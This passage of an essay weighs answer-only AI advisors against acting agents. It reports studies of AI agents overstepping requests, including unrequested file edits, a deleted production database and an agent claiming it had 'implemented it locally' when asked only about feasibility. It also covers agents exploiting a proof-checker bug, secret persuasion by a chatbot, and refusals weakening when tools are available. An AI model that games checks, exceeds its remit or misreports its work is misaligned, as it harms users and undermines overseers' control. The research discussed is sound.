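In these experiments, the researchers instructed AI systems to persuade people and paid the people to talk to them about a set subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there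 was a natural opening in the conversation.

After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points in votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. Those who did usually saw a brief mention. Users in this group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

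Velez and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a company could quietly change millions of minds by altering a chatbot's instructions. Their result is less reassuring about an advisor that people consult on the same question it aims to influence. A council that asks for a plan for 2060 has raised the subject itself and will read the answer at length, which is more like the open conversation. The tenfold gap is also a reason for caution about small trials in general, because a large effect under controlled conditions almost disappeared in everyday use.

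### Users with harmful aims

Human review gives no protection when the user wants to poison a reservoir. Developers therefore train advisors to refuse some requests, but a dangerous request can look just like a legitimate one.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user plan remarks that would make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely target of such remarks and asked which tactics to expect, Claude listed them. Mattsson and colleagues ask whether a cleverer answer could help the target without helping the bully.

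In its main model, a defender and an attacker play a game once, and whatever one gains the other loses. Both know what every combination of moves would lead to, but they may lack the computing power to work out their best strategies. The AI is an oracle without that limit. It has no information about who is asking, so the attacker can also get any advice it gives the defender.

Suppose a town has one guard for a reservoir and a pumping station. An attack on the unguarded reservoir does 3 units of damage and an attack on the unguarded station does 1, while an attack on the guarded site does none. If the guard is at the reservoir with probability p, the expected damage is:

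3(1 − p) from an attack on the reservoir

p from an attack on the station

The oracle advises the town to set p at 75 per cent, which makes both figures 0.75. Any other value would make one of them higher. An attacker who learns this can easily work out a matching strategy. If the attacker chooses the reservoir with probability q, the expected damage is 1 − q when the guard is at the reservoir and 3q when the guard is at the station. When q is 25 per cent, the attacker can expect 0.75 units of damage wherever the guard stands.

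With hundreds of sites, the hard part is working out which ones the best strategies involve. The defender's strategy reveals this, so the attacker only has to solve a set of linear equations, and many processors can share that work. Mattsson and colleagues proved that this holds for almost all games of this type. Finding the attacker's strategy without knowing the defender's belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe many processors cannot greatly speed up.

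Their theorem follows from this. It assumes that the attacker can solve such equations and everything the defender can solve. The oracle then cannot do all three of these things: always tell the defender enough to find the best strategy, leave the attacker unable to do the same in at least one game, and give both the same advice. If the attacker needs the help, the oracle can do any two of them, by advising the defender in private, publishing its advice, or saying nothing.

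The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It counts advice as harmful if the attacker can work out the best strategy from it, even if this doesn't hurt the defender. A town that follows the oracle's advice expects 0.75 units of damage from an attack on either site, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the town's strategy. The danger is to towns that never asked for advice. For example, a town that always guards its reservoir suffers no damage from a naive attacker who always attacks the reservoir, but it expects 0.75 units from an attacker who has read the advice.

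The theorem also requires the oracle to give full help in every game, and a more selective oracle can sometimes do better. In a second model, the players lack information instead of computing power. There are four equally likely situations. Only the defender's move matters in two of them, and only the attacker's matters in the other two. If neither player knows the situation, each wins half the time. If the oracle always reveals it, each player wins the two situations they control, so each still wins half the time. If the oracle reveals the situation only in the defender's two, the defender wins both of those and half of the rest, or 75 per cent overall.

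An oracle's silence can backfire, though. In another of the paper's examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an oracle meant only to help can prove that a strong defender is strong. Attackers then take the oracle's silence as a sign that the defender is weak and launch a major attack. The defender's average result falls from 2 without the oracle to −3.5 with it.

The assumption most open to change is that the oracle cannot tell its users apart. Developers already limit early access to some of their most capable models to approved organisations. An advisor could also ask follow-up questions that a real target could answer more easily than a bully. However, Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker may invent convincing answers, or behave well for several conversations to get valuable advice later. Making advice deliberately vaguer would also hinder attackers,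 but developers have commercial reasons to give honest customers the best answer they can.

### When good advice weakens the ability to decide

Advice may do harm even if the user means well and every answer is truthful. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) reject the common view that an AI is safe if it does what people intend, because that view treats intentions as fixed. People form their intentions partly in response to what they read, including an AI's answers, so a system designed to satisfy people's wishes can succeed by changing them. They argue that people could lose agency, meaning control over their own present and future goals, even if the AI never seeks power, lies or forces anyone to do anything.

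Suppose the council asks its advisor for three plans every year and picks one. The advisor learns which plans the council tends to pick and offers similar ones, and the town's engineers stop drafting their own. After twenty years the council still chooses freely among the three plans, but nobody in the town could draft an alternative.

Mitelut and colleagues used simple simulations to show how this might begin. Their program learned by trial and error which actions to recommend, and chance differences in early results could grow into lasting biases. When the program could also influence people's values, it changed their goals drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than all other influences combined. Simulated people may be much easier to influence than real ones. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that their chatbot's effect grew from week to week, but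 they studied one political issue for only eight weeks, and the process could take decades.

One objection is that people who ask for help also intend to stay in charge of their lives, so an AI that properly served their intentions would already protect their agency. Mitelut and colleagues reply that the AI could change this intention. They want designers to measure a system's effect on agency separately from how well it satisfies its users, and they suggest fixed limits on how far it may influence people's values. They also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to make these assessments, because people won't be able to foresee the effects. People would then have to rely on another long-range forecast that they couldn't check.

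## Whether acting makes a system better at answering

Designs such as LawZero's Predictor keep a system from acting in the world, so people have to carry out any plans it produces. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this restriction would also make the system's answers worse. His "tool AI" only turns data into an output such as a label or a probability, and people do everything else. He expects agents to displace such tools, partly for economic reasons and partly because agents will be more intelligent. The methods that teach a system which actions to take can also teach it which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up.

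Suppose a water main 1,024 metres long has one leak, and flow readings are normal upstream of it and low downstream. Engineers could find the leak to within a metre by taking a reading at every metre mark, 1,023 in all. A system that chooses each spot after seeing the previous result needs only 10, because it can start in the middle and halve the remaining stretch each time. Finding the leak to within half a metre takes about twice as many readings with the fixed plan, but only one more with the halving plan. Branwen cites a 2010 survey by Settles that gives the general form of this result for a simple learning problem. The number of examples needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε for a system that doesn't choose its examples, but only to log(1/ε) for one that does.

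Choosing each reading based on the last one reduces the number of readings needed, whoever takes them. An advisor could name a spot, wait for a worker to take the reading, and then name the next. Karnofsky's tool could do this too, since it can report which further data would help. Ten trips along a pipe are manageable, but a method that needs a million rounds would be impractical if a person had to take part in each one.

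### The proof that an agent can always match an advisor

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can decide to do nothing except reply, and it then behaves just like an advisor. Let T be the set of behaviours open to the advisor and A the set open to the agent. Every behaviour in T is also in A, so:

best score in A ≥ best score in T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best behaviour available to each system, and a real system has to discover which behaviour is best. Branwen himself says that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help, and enough time afterwards for the gains to make up for performing worse while it learned.

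Suppose an advisor answers 80 per cent of a town's questions correctly. An agent could do the same, or it could run a small trial before each answer. Whether trials help is unknown at first, so the agent tests them on ten of its first 20 questions. If trials mislead it and lower its accuracy to 60 per cent, it gets 14 of the 20 right on average. If they raise its accuracy to 90 per cent, it gets 17. It then uses the better method for later questions.

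| Questions in total | Advisor | Agent, if trials mislead | Agent, if trials help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| 100 | 80 | 78 | 89 |

Over 100 questions, the agent risks losing two correct answers for a chance to gain nine, but over 20 it risks losing two for a chance to gain only one. Even these figures are too favorable to the agent, because ten results for each method will sometimes point to the wrong one. Learning some things by acting can also do more harm than a wrong answer. A system that sent river water through a whole town's old lead pipes to learn how the water affects them would get an accurate result, but it would also expose the residents to lead.

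The proof also doesn't cover how hard each system is to build. Branwen accepts that systems with more choices are harder to implement, can need much more computing power to train, and may need more or less data. He claims that they end up better, and that the gap probably grows as computers become more powerful and datasets get larger. So someone could accept the whole proof and still think that advisors are easier to build. Branwen notes that someone could also accept that agents are never worse than advisors but hold that the two are equally intelligent.

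It is also hard to say what counts as a better answer. Suppose a bank's regulator asks an agent whether there will be a run on the bank, and scores it on accuracy. If the agent can move large deposits, it can predict a run, start one, and be right almost every time. It then scores higher than the advisor without knowing anything more about banks. The inequality holds in this case too, which is a reason not to read it as a claim about understanding.

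### Thinking, looking things up and changing things

Branwen finds "agentiness" at many levels. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, it can pick its examples or adjust the size of its weight updates. Other programs can search for a better network design, and a system can run experiments in its environment. He argues that many layers, rather than a hard boundary, separate an algorithm from its environment, and that a system becomes more capable as it controls more of them.

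For safety, a more useful question is what changes outside the machine. When a system drops an unpromising line of proof and tries another, it uses time and electricity and changes nothing else. When it uses a calculator, a search engine or a proof checker, it gets information from a tool designed to leave the rest of the world unchanged. Closing a valve, sending an email or raising the price of water in one district changes the world, even if the system does it only to learn something.

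An advisor can do a lot of the first two and still give people only information. Branwen's tool is much more restricted. In its purest form, it is a fixed function that cannot spend extra computation on a hard question. Much of his evidence shows that this sort of tool is a poor design, and he is surely right. Networks that can focus on the relevant parts of their input do better than networks that can't, and language models are built around that ability. But this evidence doesn't show that a system has to open valves to give good advice about them.

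His best-known example is AlphaGo, which he classifies under actions external to the agent. It first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it reached positions that never occur in human games. This is strong evidence that trying things out teaches more than watching. However, AlphaGo played these games inside a computer without changing anything outside it, and there is no equally exact simulator of a town.

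The case for letting a system act in the world is stronger when it has only records to learn from and those records have gaps. Branwen points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so data from their work contain almost no examples of them. If no competent engineer has ever closed two particular valves at once, a system trained on the town's logs may be unable to predict what would happen. He concludes that such a tool can be dangerous without being an agent, because it may fail badly in any unfamiliar situation.

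Records can mislead even where they have no gaps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists this as a possible obstacle for systems trained on other people's behaviour. Suppose engineers lower the water pressure whenever a resident phones to report a burst pipe, and the logs contain the pressure changes but not the calls. A model that learns from the logs will connect low pressure with bursts. If it then lowers the pressure itself, it may conclude that a pipe has burst, because it treats its own action as evidence that a resident called. A system that has changed the pressure many times and seen what followed would not make this mistake. Neither would an advisor whose users ran a few such trials and gave it the results, or one that already knew why engineers lower the pressure.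 The report leaves open when second-hand experience is enough in practice.

### A test that cannot be passed without acting

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a much-discussed test of these abilities that uses a collection of video games. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests and competitions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of move, including undo and clicking on a cell, but isn't told what the moves do or how to win. Ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and at least two of them completed it.

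The score depends on efficiency. If a good human player needs h moves to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores:

(h / a)²

An AI can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by using fewer moves than the person it is compared with. If it takes twice as many moves it gets 25 per cent, and if it takes ten times as many it gets 1 per cent. Only moves that affect the game count, so reasoning and tool use don't lower the score. The scoring therefore rewards a system for working things out internally instead of trying them in the game.

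| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the score of 100 per cent, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 for the same model.

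Every system in the table had to act in the games, so the scores cannot show whether acting improves answers. The gap between the last two columns is more informative because they compare two setups with the same model and available moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it gets long.

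| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra effort raised the score by 24 points when the model had only its notes, perhaps because it had to work out again what it had failed to write down, but made almost no difference when its reasoning was preserved. At medium effort the run also cost about $19,000 instead of $48,000. Better memory can therefore produce a large improvement without giving a system any new power over the outside world. Designers who limit an advisor's memory for safety should expect some loss of performance on long problems, though they could let it keep its reasoning while it works on one question and erase it afterwards.

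According to the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, the 99.9 per cent score came from the harness, which is the program around the model. The harness explains the September gap but not the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months on the standard setup. A harness also does not always help. *ARC-AGI-3* describes early tests in which a harness built by researchers at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another.

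### What instruments add

Zeng and colleagues tested how much writing and running code helps a model. Their harness has the model write a program that reproduces the game's rules, check it against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program before making them. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent without the harness and 95.4 per cent with it. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher level of effort and kept the better result, which favours the harness somewhat but is unlikely to account for a gap of 82 points.

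A planner with an accurate simulation of the game makes most of its mistakes in the simulation. It still needs real moves to discover the rules, but fewer. An advisor could work the same way for the town if engineers supplied the observations, though the quality of those observations would limit how accurately it could simulate the water system.

None of this requires a connection to the wider world. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model on a single graphics processor with no internet access and scored 75.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Each agent tried short batches of moves and saved files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. None of the agents trained on the test games, although one of the two submissions that Frieder selected for the competition used a model with additional reinforcement learning.

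The same work includes ARC-AGI-2, a test that is much closer to answering a question because the system has nothing to explore and no moves to make. It sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Frieder scored 87.2 per cent by having separate agents write programs for the rule and test them on the examples. Another agent then examined their solutions and revised the answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, finds that the leading entries of 2025 also proposed an answer, checked it and tried again. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026, and that all the winning systems can run offline. These systems choose what to compute and use instruments heavily, but they only give answers.

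Tools are harmless only as long as they work as intended. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems got hard, one agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The agents only had to produce proofs, so the same could happen with an advisor. An advisor with a search engine could also misuse the search engine, because every query it sends is a message to someone else's computer.

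### Mathematics from a single prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with new results on open mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says most of the problems took only one prompt.

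This is close to the best evidence that a system can give new and valuable answers without acting in the world. Nobody had to run a trial, and the manuscripts are text that people can read, check, and use or ignore. These results would refute Branwen's argument if it meant that an answering system must stay mediocre.

Branwen's actual claim is weaker, and the results are compatible with it. A model may do a great deal of work before it replies to a single prompt. According to the Free Press Journal article, most results took an average of about three hours of thinking. In that time, a model has to decide many times which approach to continue and which to abandon, and Branwen counts these internal choices as agency. The number of prompts also doesn't show whether the model ran programs or looked things up. Measuring how much such tools contribute would require a controlled comparison. OpenAI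 could, for example, give the same model a new set of unsolved problems twice, once with a search engine and a way to run code and once with neither.

The single prompt also doesn't show how the model learned. If its training included reinforcement learning, as is now usual, part of its skill came from trial and error, as AlphaGo's did, and it may also have developed a habit of thinking about its grader. Banning the model from acting after release doesn't undo either effect.

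Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject. Everything needed to settle a conjecture follows from its definitions and axioms, so a system can in principle reach the answer by thinking for longer. It cannot work out how much water leaks from a pipe this way if nobody has measured the pipe.

### Where somebody has to act

Genewein and colleagues conclude that a system could in theory be highly intelligent without being an agent, as an oracle would be. But they add, in a qualification Branwen would welcome, that a system that answers questions in a persistent world, where its replies affect what happens next, is already an agent whose actions are pieces of text. It has less control than an agent with more ways to act.

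Elsewhere they discuss a possible limit on all systems that learn mainly from human writing. Their example is a modern language model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If new concepts have to come from raw observation, a system can propose them as fast as it can compute, but somebody must test them in experiments that run only as fast as chemicals react or organisms grow.

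The thought experiment is a guess, and the mathematical results give some reason to doubt it, because an AI that found a completely new construction for a proof did more than recombine old ones. The point about testing is stronger, but it requires only that somebody acts, and people can do that. A laboratory could run the experiments that an advisor suggests and report the results, much as the worker reads the flow meter. A day of human review adds little delay to an experiment that takes three months, but it makes the work impossible when each experiment takes a second and the system needs a million of them. The disadvantage of an advisor therefore depends mostly on how quickly actions produce results, and it should be small for a town's water supply in 2060 and large for a trading program.

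Genewein and colleagues nevertheless expect the most influential systems to combine these abilities in fully autonomous agents, because of economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. This is mainly a prediction about what people will choose to build, and it would remain plausible even if an advisor's answers were as good as an agent's.

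## What changes when answers are connected to actions

A wrapper is a program that asks an advisor what to do, carries out the answer and asks again. It turns an advisor into an agent, and its core fits on three lines:

```
action = advisor(goal, record)
result = carry_out(action)
record = record + action + result
```

The wrapper repeats these lines until the advisor reports that it has finished, or until the time or money runs out.

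Suppose a town wants its reservoir at least 60 per cent full. The advisor requests a gauge reading, and the wrapper reads the gauge and adds "58 per cent" to the record. The advisor then answers that the inflow pump should run faster, and the wrapper sends the new setting to the pump. An hour later the advisor requests another reading, gets 61 per cent, and reports that it has finished. The advisor has produced only text, and an engineer could have used the same text to read the gauge and adjust the pump by hand.

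The wrapper also keeps the goal in place from one question to the next, and its record works as a memory. An advisor may lack both. The Scientist AI was designed to have no memory between questions, but sending it the whole record with each question would give it one. A developer can also add a line to the wrapper that requires a person to approve each action before the wrapper carries it out. That approval step is much of the difference between an assistant that proposes actions and one that takes them.

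### Tallinn's master program

Jaan Tallinn thought that a wrapper could undo any safety an advisor offered. In the emails published as Karnofsky and Tallinn, he described three possibilities for a "limited oracle", a machine that only predicts. If it can't foresee what changes to its own code and hardware would do, he argued, it isn't really more powerful than its makers. If it can foresee this and makes the changes, it enters a runaway cycle of self-improvement. The third possibility is an oracle that could improve itself but doesn't, because it lacks the drive or something prevents it.

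Karnofsky's map-like advisor belongs in the last group. Tallinn considered it unstable because someone need only connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the advisor for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends them. A master program could also request improvements to the advisor's code and install them, which would start the runaway cycle after all.

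Tallinn was too quick to dismiss the oracle that can't improve itself. Karnofsky pointed out that a machine might be able to design weapons and cure diseases without knowing how to improve its own method of prediction. The master program would work with that machine too, so the objection doesn't depend on self-improvement.

Karnofsky's main reply was that a map program doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He thought even a greedy owner would rather read the machine's plans than let it act on its own. Tallinn then asked about a world with several competing machines, where each group would be under enormous pressure to cut the time its machine spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it mattered much, because the first reckless person to switch on such a machine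 would probably win outright.

Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn said he understood Karnofsky to be at least 99 per cent sure that three claims were all true: the first artificial general intelligence would be a map-like advisor, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. If the claims are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7 per cent for the combination to reach 99 per cent. Tallinn put the combination below 10 per cent based only on the number of claims, and probably below 1 per cent once he considered other evidence.

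### The same model with and without tools

A language model's answers depend on whether it is connected to anything, although both men assumed that an advisor's would not. In research on this, a "tool" is a function that the model can call through a wrapper, such as a calculator or a bank transfer. The term is unrelated to Karnofsky's "tool AI".

The cleanest comparison comes from Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 models harmful requests with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. Each model answered both directly and in a loop where it could zoom in, label objects, read text in the picture or run code on it. All 11 refused less often in the loop. The share of requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with increases from 14.6 to 16.8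 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 38.7 to 51.3 per cent for GLM-5V-Turbo.

These tools change nothing outside the machine, and the final output is still an answer, so the power to act can't explain the rise. The tools' results don't seem to explain it either. Takehi and colleagues tested a fake zoom that always returned the original picture, and the failure rate was 34.2 per cent, almost the same as the 34.0 per cent with the real zoom. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer lowered the failure rate, which fits their suggestion that a long record makes the request easier to overlook. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change is already present when a tool is merely available. An advisor that uses tools therefore needs its own safety tests, even if it never acts on the outside world.

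The gap can be much larger when the tools carry out actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was for ordinary chat, and another gave the model tools that could, for example, change a student's grade or wire money. A fixed set of rules identified forbidden calls, such as a payment without the required authorisation. The last three columns of the table show how often the model made a forbidden call when it had tools, counting only requests it had refused in chat.

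| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Neutral instructions | With a safety reminder | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

These are fairly small, older models, and some of the gap may come from the wording of the requests, since only the versions with tools mentioned the tools by name. Command R's low figures also make it look safer than it was. Under standard prompting it called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

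Gupta and colleagues also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented some of the forbidden calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool, so the weaker activity explains only part of the failure.

The results were even starker in a simulated bank. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two models that no transfer could exceed $1,000. As a chatbot, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With a payment tool and the same prompts, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63 per cent of ordinary cases and in 85 per cent of cases where the prompt called the transfer something like an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B broke the rules in up to 18 per cent of its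 written answers, depending on the type of request, and in up to 76 per cent of cases with the tool. A chatbot cannot move money, so the experiment compares a model's written advice with its actions. That comparison would still matter to a bank that had tested only the chatbot.

A model's words and actions sometimes conflict within one conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with prompts designed to get round their safety training. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, although it had called the tools that retrieve and export the protected data. Even with extra safety instructions, there were 219 cases in which a model refused a request in its final message after making a forbidden tool call. A filter that blocked such calls reduced leaks of personal information from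 all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted the calls.

Asking a model how it would behave as an agent doesn't help much either. *AgentHabit* (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about their own habits, and 91 per cent of the answers were that the model would consult the user both before and during a task. When given everyday tasks, the models did this 16 per cent of the time.

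### Doing more than anyone asked

The requests in those experiments were harmful or broke a stated rule, but agents also overstep when the request is harmless. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real sessions with coding agents and had another AI continue each one in the user's place, asking only questions. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files anyway in 6 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When the simulated user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

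A human checker thought some of these edits didn't matter because they affected only comments or documentation. By that standard, only about 55 per cent of the flagged sessions would count. But agents also exceed real users' requests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, attributes 10.2 per cent of the failures it found to this behaviour, which sometimes involved treating a request for an explanation as permission to change the code. A chatbot that misreads a question like this writes an unnecessary paragraph, which the user can ignore.

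How often an agent oversteps depends heavily on the software around the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 tests on harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that contained two junk files and the only copy of some passwords. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the agent did something unauthorised in 27.7 per cent of tests in Claude Code, 10.4 per cent in Gemini CLI, 5.4 per cent in Codex CLI and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

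OpenHands also completed 75 per cent of its tasks across the models tested, slightly more than the others. Asking first therefore didn't stop the agent from getting the work done, although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that took too long and didn't measure how much of a person's time the questions took. In a sample of the cases the automatic checker flagged, about a quarter were harmless, which is far too few to explain the 26-point gap.

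*SNARE* (2026), which generated scenarios to provoke this behaviour, found it in about one in five harmless tasks across four agents and five models. Much of what agents add is clutter, such as the unrequested test and draft files that *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports in up to 79 per cent of runs on one type of task. Some unrequested actions are much more harmful. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the company PocketOS's production database and its backup in 2026.

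### Why removing the reviewer pays

People connect advisors to tools despite these failures because waiting for a person is expensive. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which a reviewer spends 10. If a machine does the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, the whole project takes 10.9 hours and runs about 9 times faster. In general, if h is the share of the original time that people still need and s is how much faster the machine does the rest:

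speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster part can speed up a whole computer program. However fast the machine gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h, which is 10 here. Doubling the machine's speed again would save 27 minutes, while removing the reviewer would save 10 hours and make the project 111 times as fast as originally.

Gwern Branwen makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and also claims that acting makes a system more intelligent. If people account for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. He adds that customers want results more than advice, and would rather be at their destination than know the best route.

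He also expects the reviewer's contribution to shrink as machines improve. His example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players did well by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

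A reviewer can still be worth the delay if mistakes are costly enough. Suppose the 10 hours of review cost 1,000 euros and prevent a loss of 500,000 euros in one project out of 200. The review then saves an average of 2,500 euros per project, so a sensible owner keeps it. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the loss, and residents the rest, the review saves the company just 500 euros. The company would then save money by removing the reviewer, even though the company and residents together would be worse off.

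The wrapper could also request approval only before actions that nobody can undo. If these take up a twentieth of the reviewing time, review falls to half an hour and the project takes 1.4 hours, about 71 times faster than before. This keeps most of the speed, but the wrapper has to recognise which actions are irreversible. For example, an agent may delete a file without detecting that it is the only copy.

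### The 2012 predictions against the record

Programmers were among those who connected answers to actions. According to Qu and colleagues, Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI run on developers' own machines and can execute commands, change files and use the network. The sessions that Lim and Neo continued came from a public collection of 5,851, recorded in 205 software projects. In at least 716 of those sessions, the agent wrote all of the code. The collection shows that people with ordinary projects found it easy and tempting to connect answers to actions, but it doesn't show what share of programmers work this way.

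That counts against Karnofsky's 2011 forecast, but he was more accurate about what would come first. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it answered questions and left people to act on the answers, much as he had imagined, though this remained the default for only a few years.

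Karnofsky also partly foresaw how human review would be relaxed. He suggested that people could give a tool more freedom to collect data by skipping steps of review once those steps had proved reliable. Developers have since relaxed review in a similar way, but for running commands and changing files as well as for collecting data. The rates of unrequested edits suggest that they sometimes did so before the steps had proved reliable.

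Of Karnofsky's answers to his critics, the one about the "race for power" has held up worst. When some critics told him that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, he replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of short-sighted greed, and wouldn't bother with research on making agents safe. But large companies sell agents openly because customers want to save time. Lim and Neo note that Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal use of agents for overreach and have published examples, so research on safe agents does have users.

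Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) was right that AI development would move towards systems that act. He argued that software asks for human advice only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which they usually don't. As evidence, he observed that AI programmers were more interested in building self-driving cars than in "just" making map programs. But his argument gave little reason to expect that the first general systems to reach the public would mostly talk to people rather than act.

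Tallinn was right that the master program would be trivial and that competition would create pressure to spend less time waiting for people. He also wrote that connecting such a program to a powerful oracle would lead to disaster. Developers have now connected language models to tools in many products, and the documented damage consists of lost databases and unwanted edits. This is only weak evidence against him, because he was describing a machine that could outperform the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming.

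### Keeping answers and actions apart

Even if agents tend to win in the market, governments or companies could agree not to build the most dangerous ones. Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) responds to the objection that oracles are pointless because such an agreement would be difficult. Byrnes argues that whatever kind of safe AI people build, a more powerful and less safe design will always be available. An agent that limits its own impact, for example, will achieve less than one that doesn't. He concludes that society will have to agree to stop somewhere and might as well stop at oracles, which could already help people develop technology and think more clearly.

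Byrnes thought that stopping there would also make the agreement easier to keep. A rogue employee could delete the part of an agent that asks for permission, whereas turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. Inspectors could also check a simple rule, such as that a general AI may only display pixels on a screen. A rule about how much impact an agent may have would be much harder to apply.

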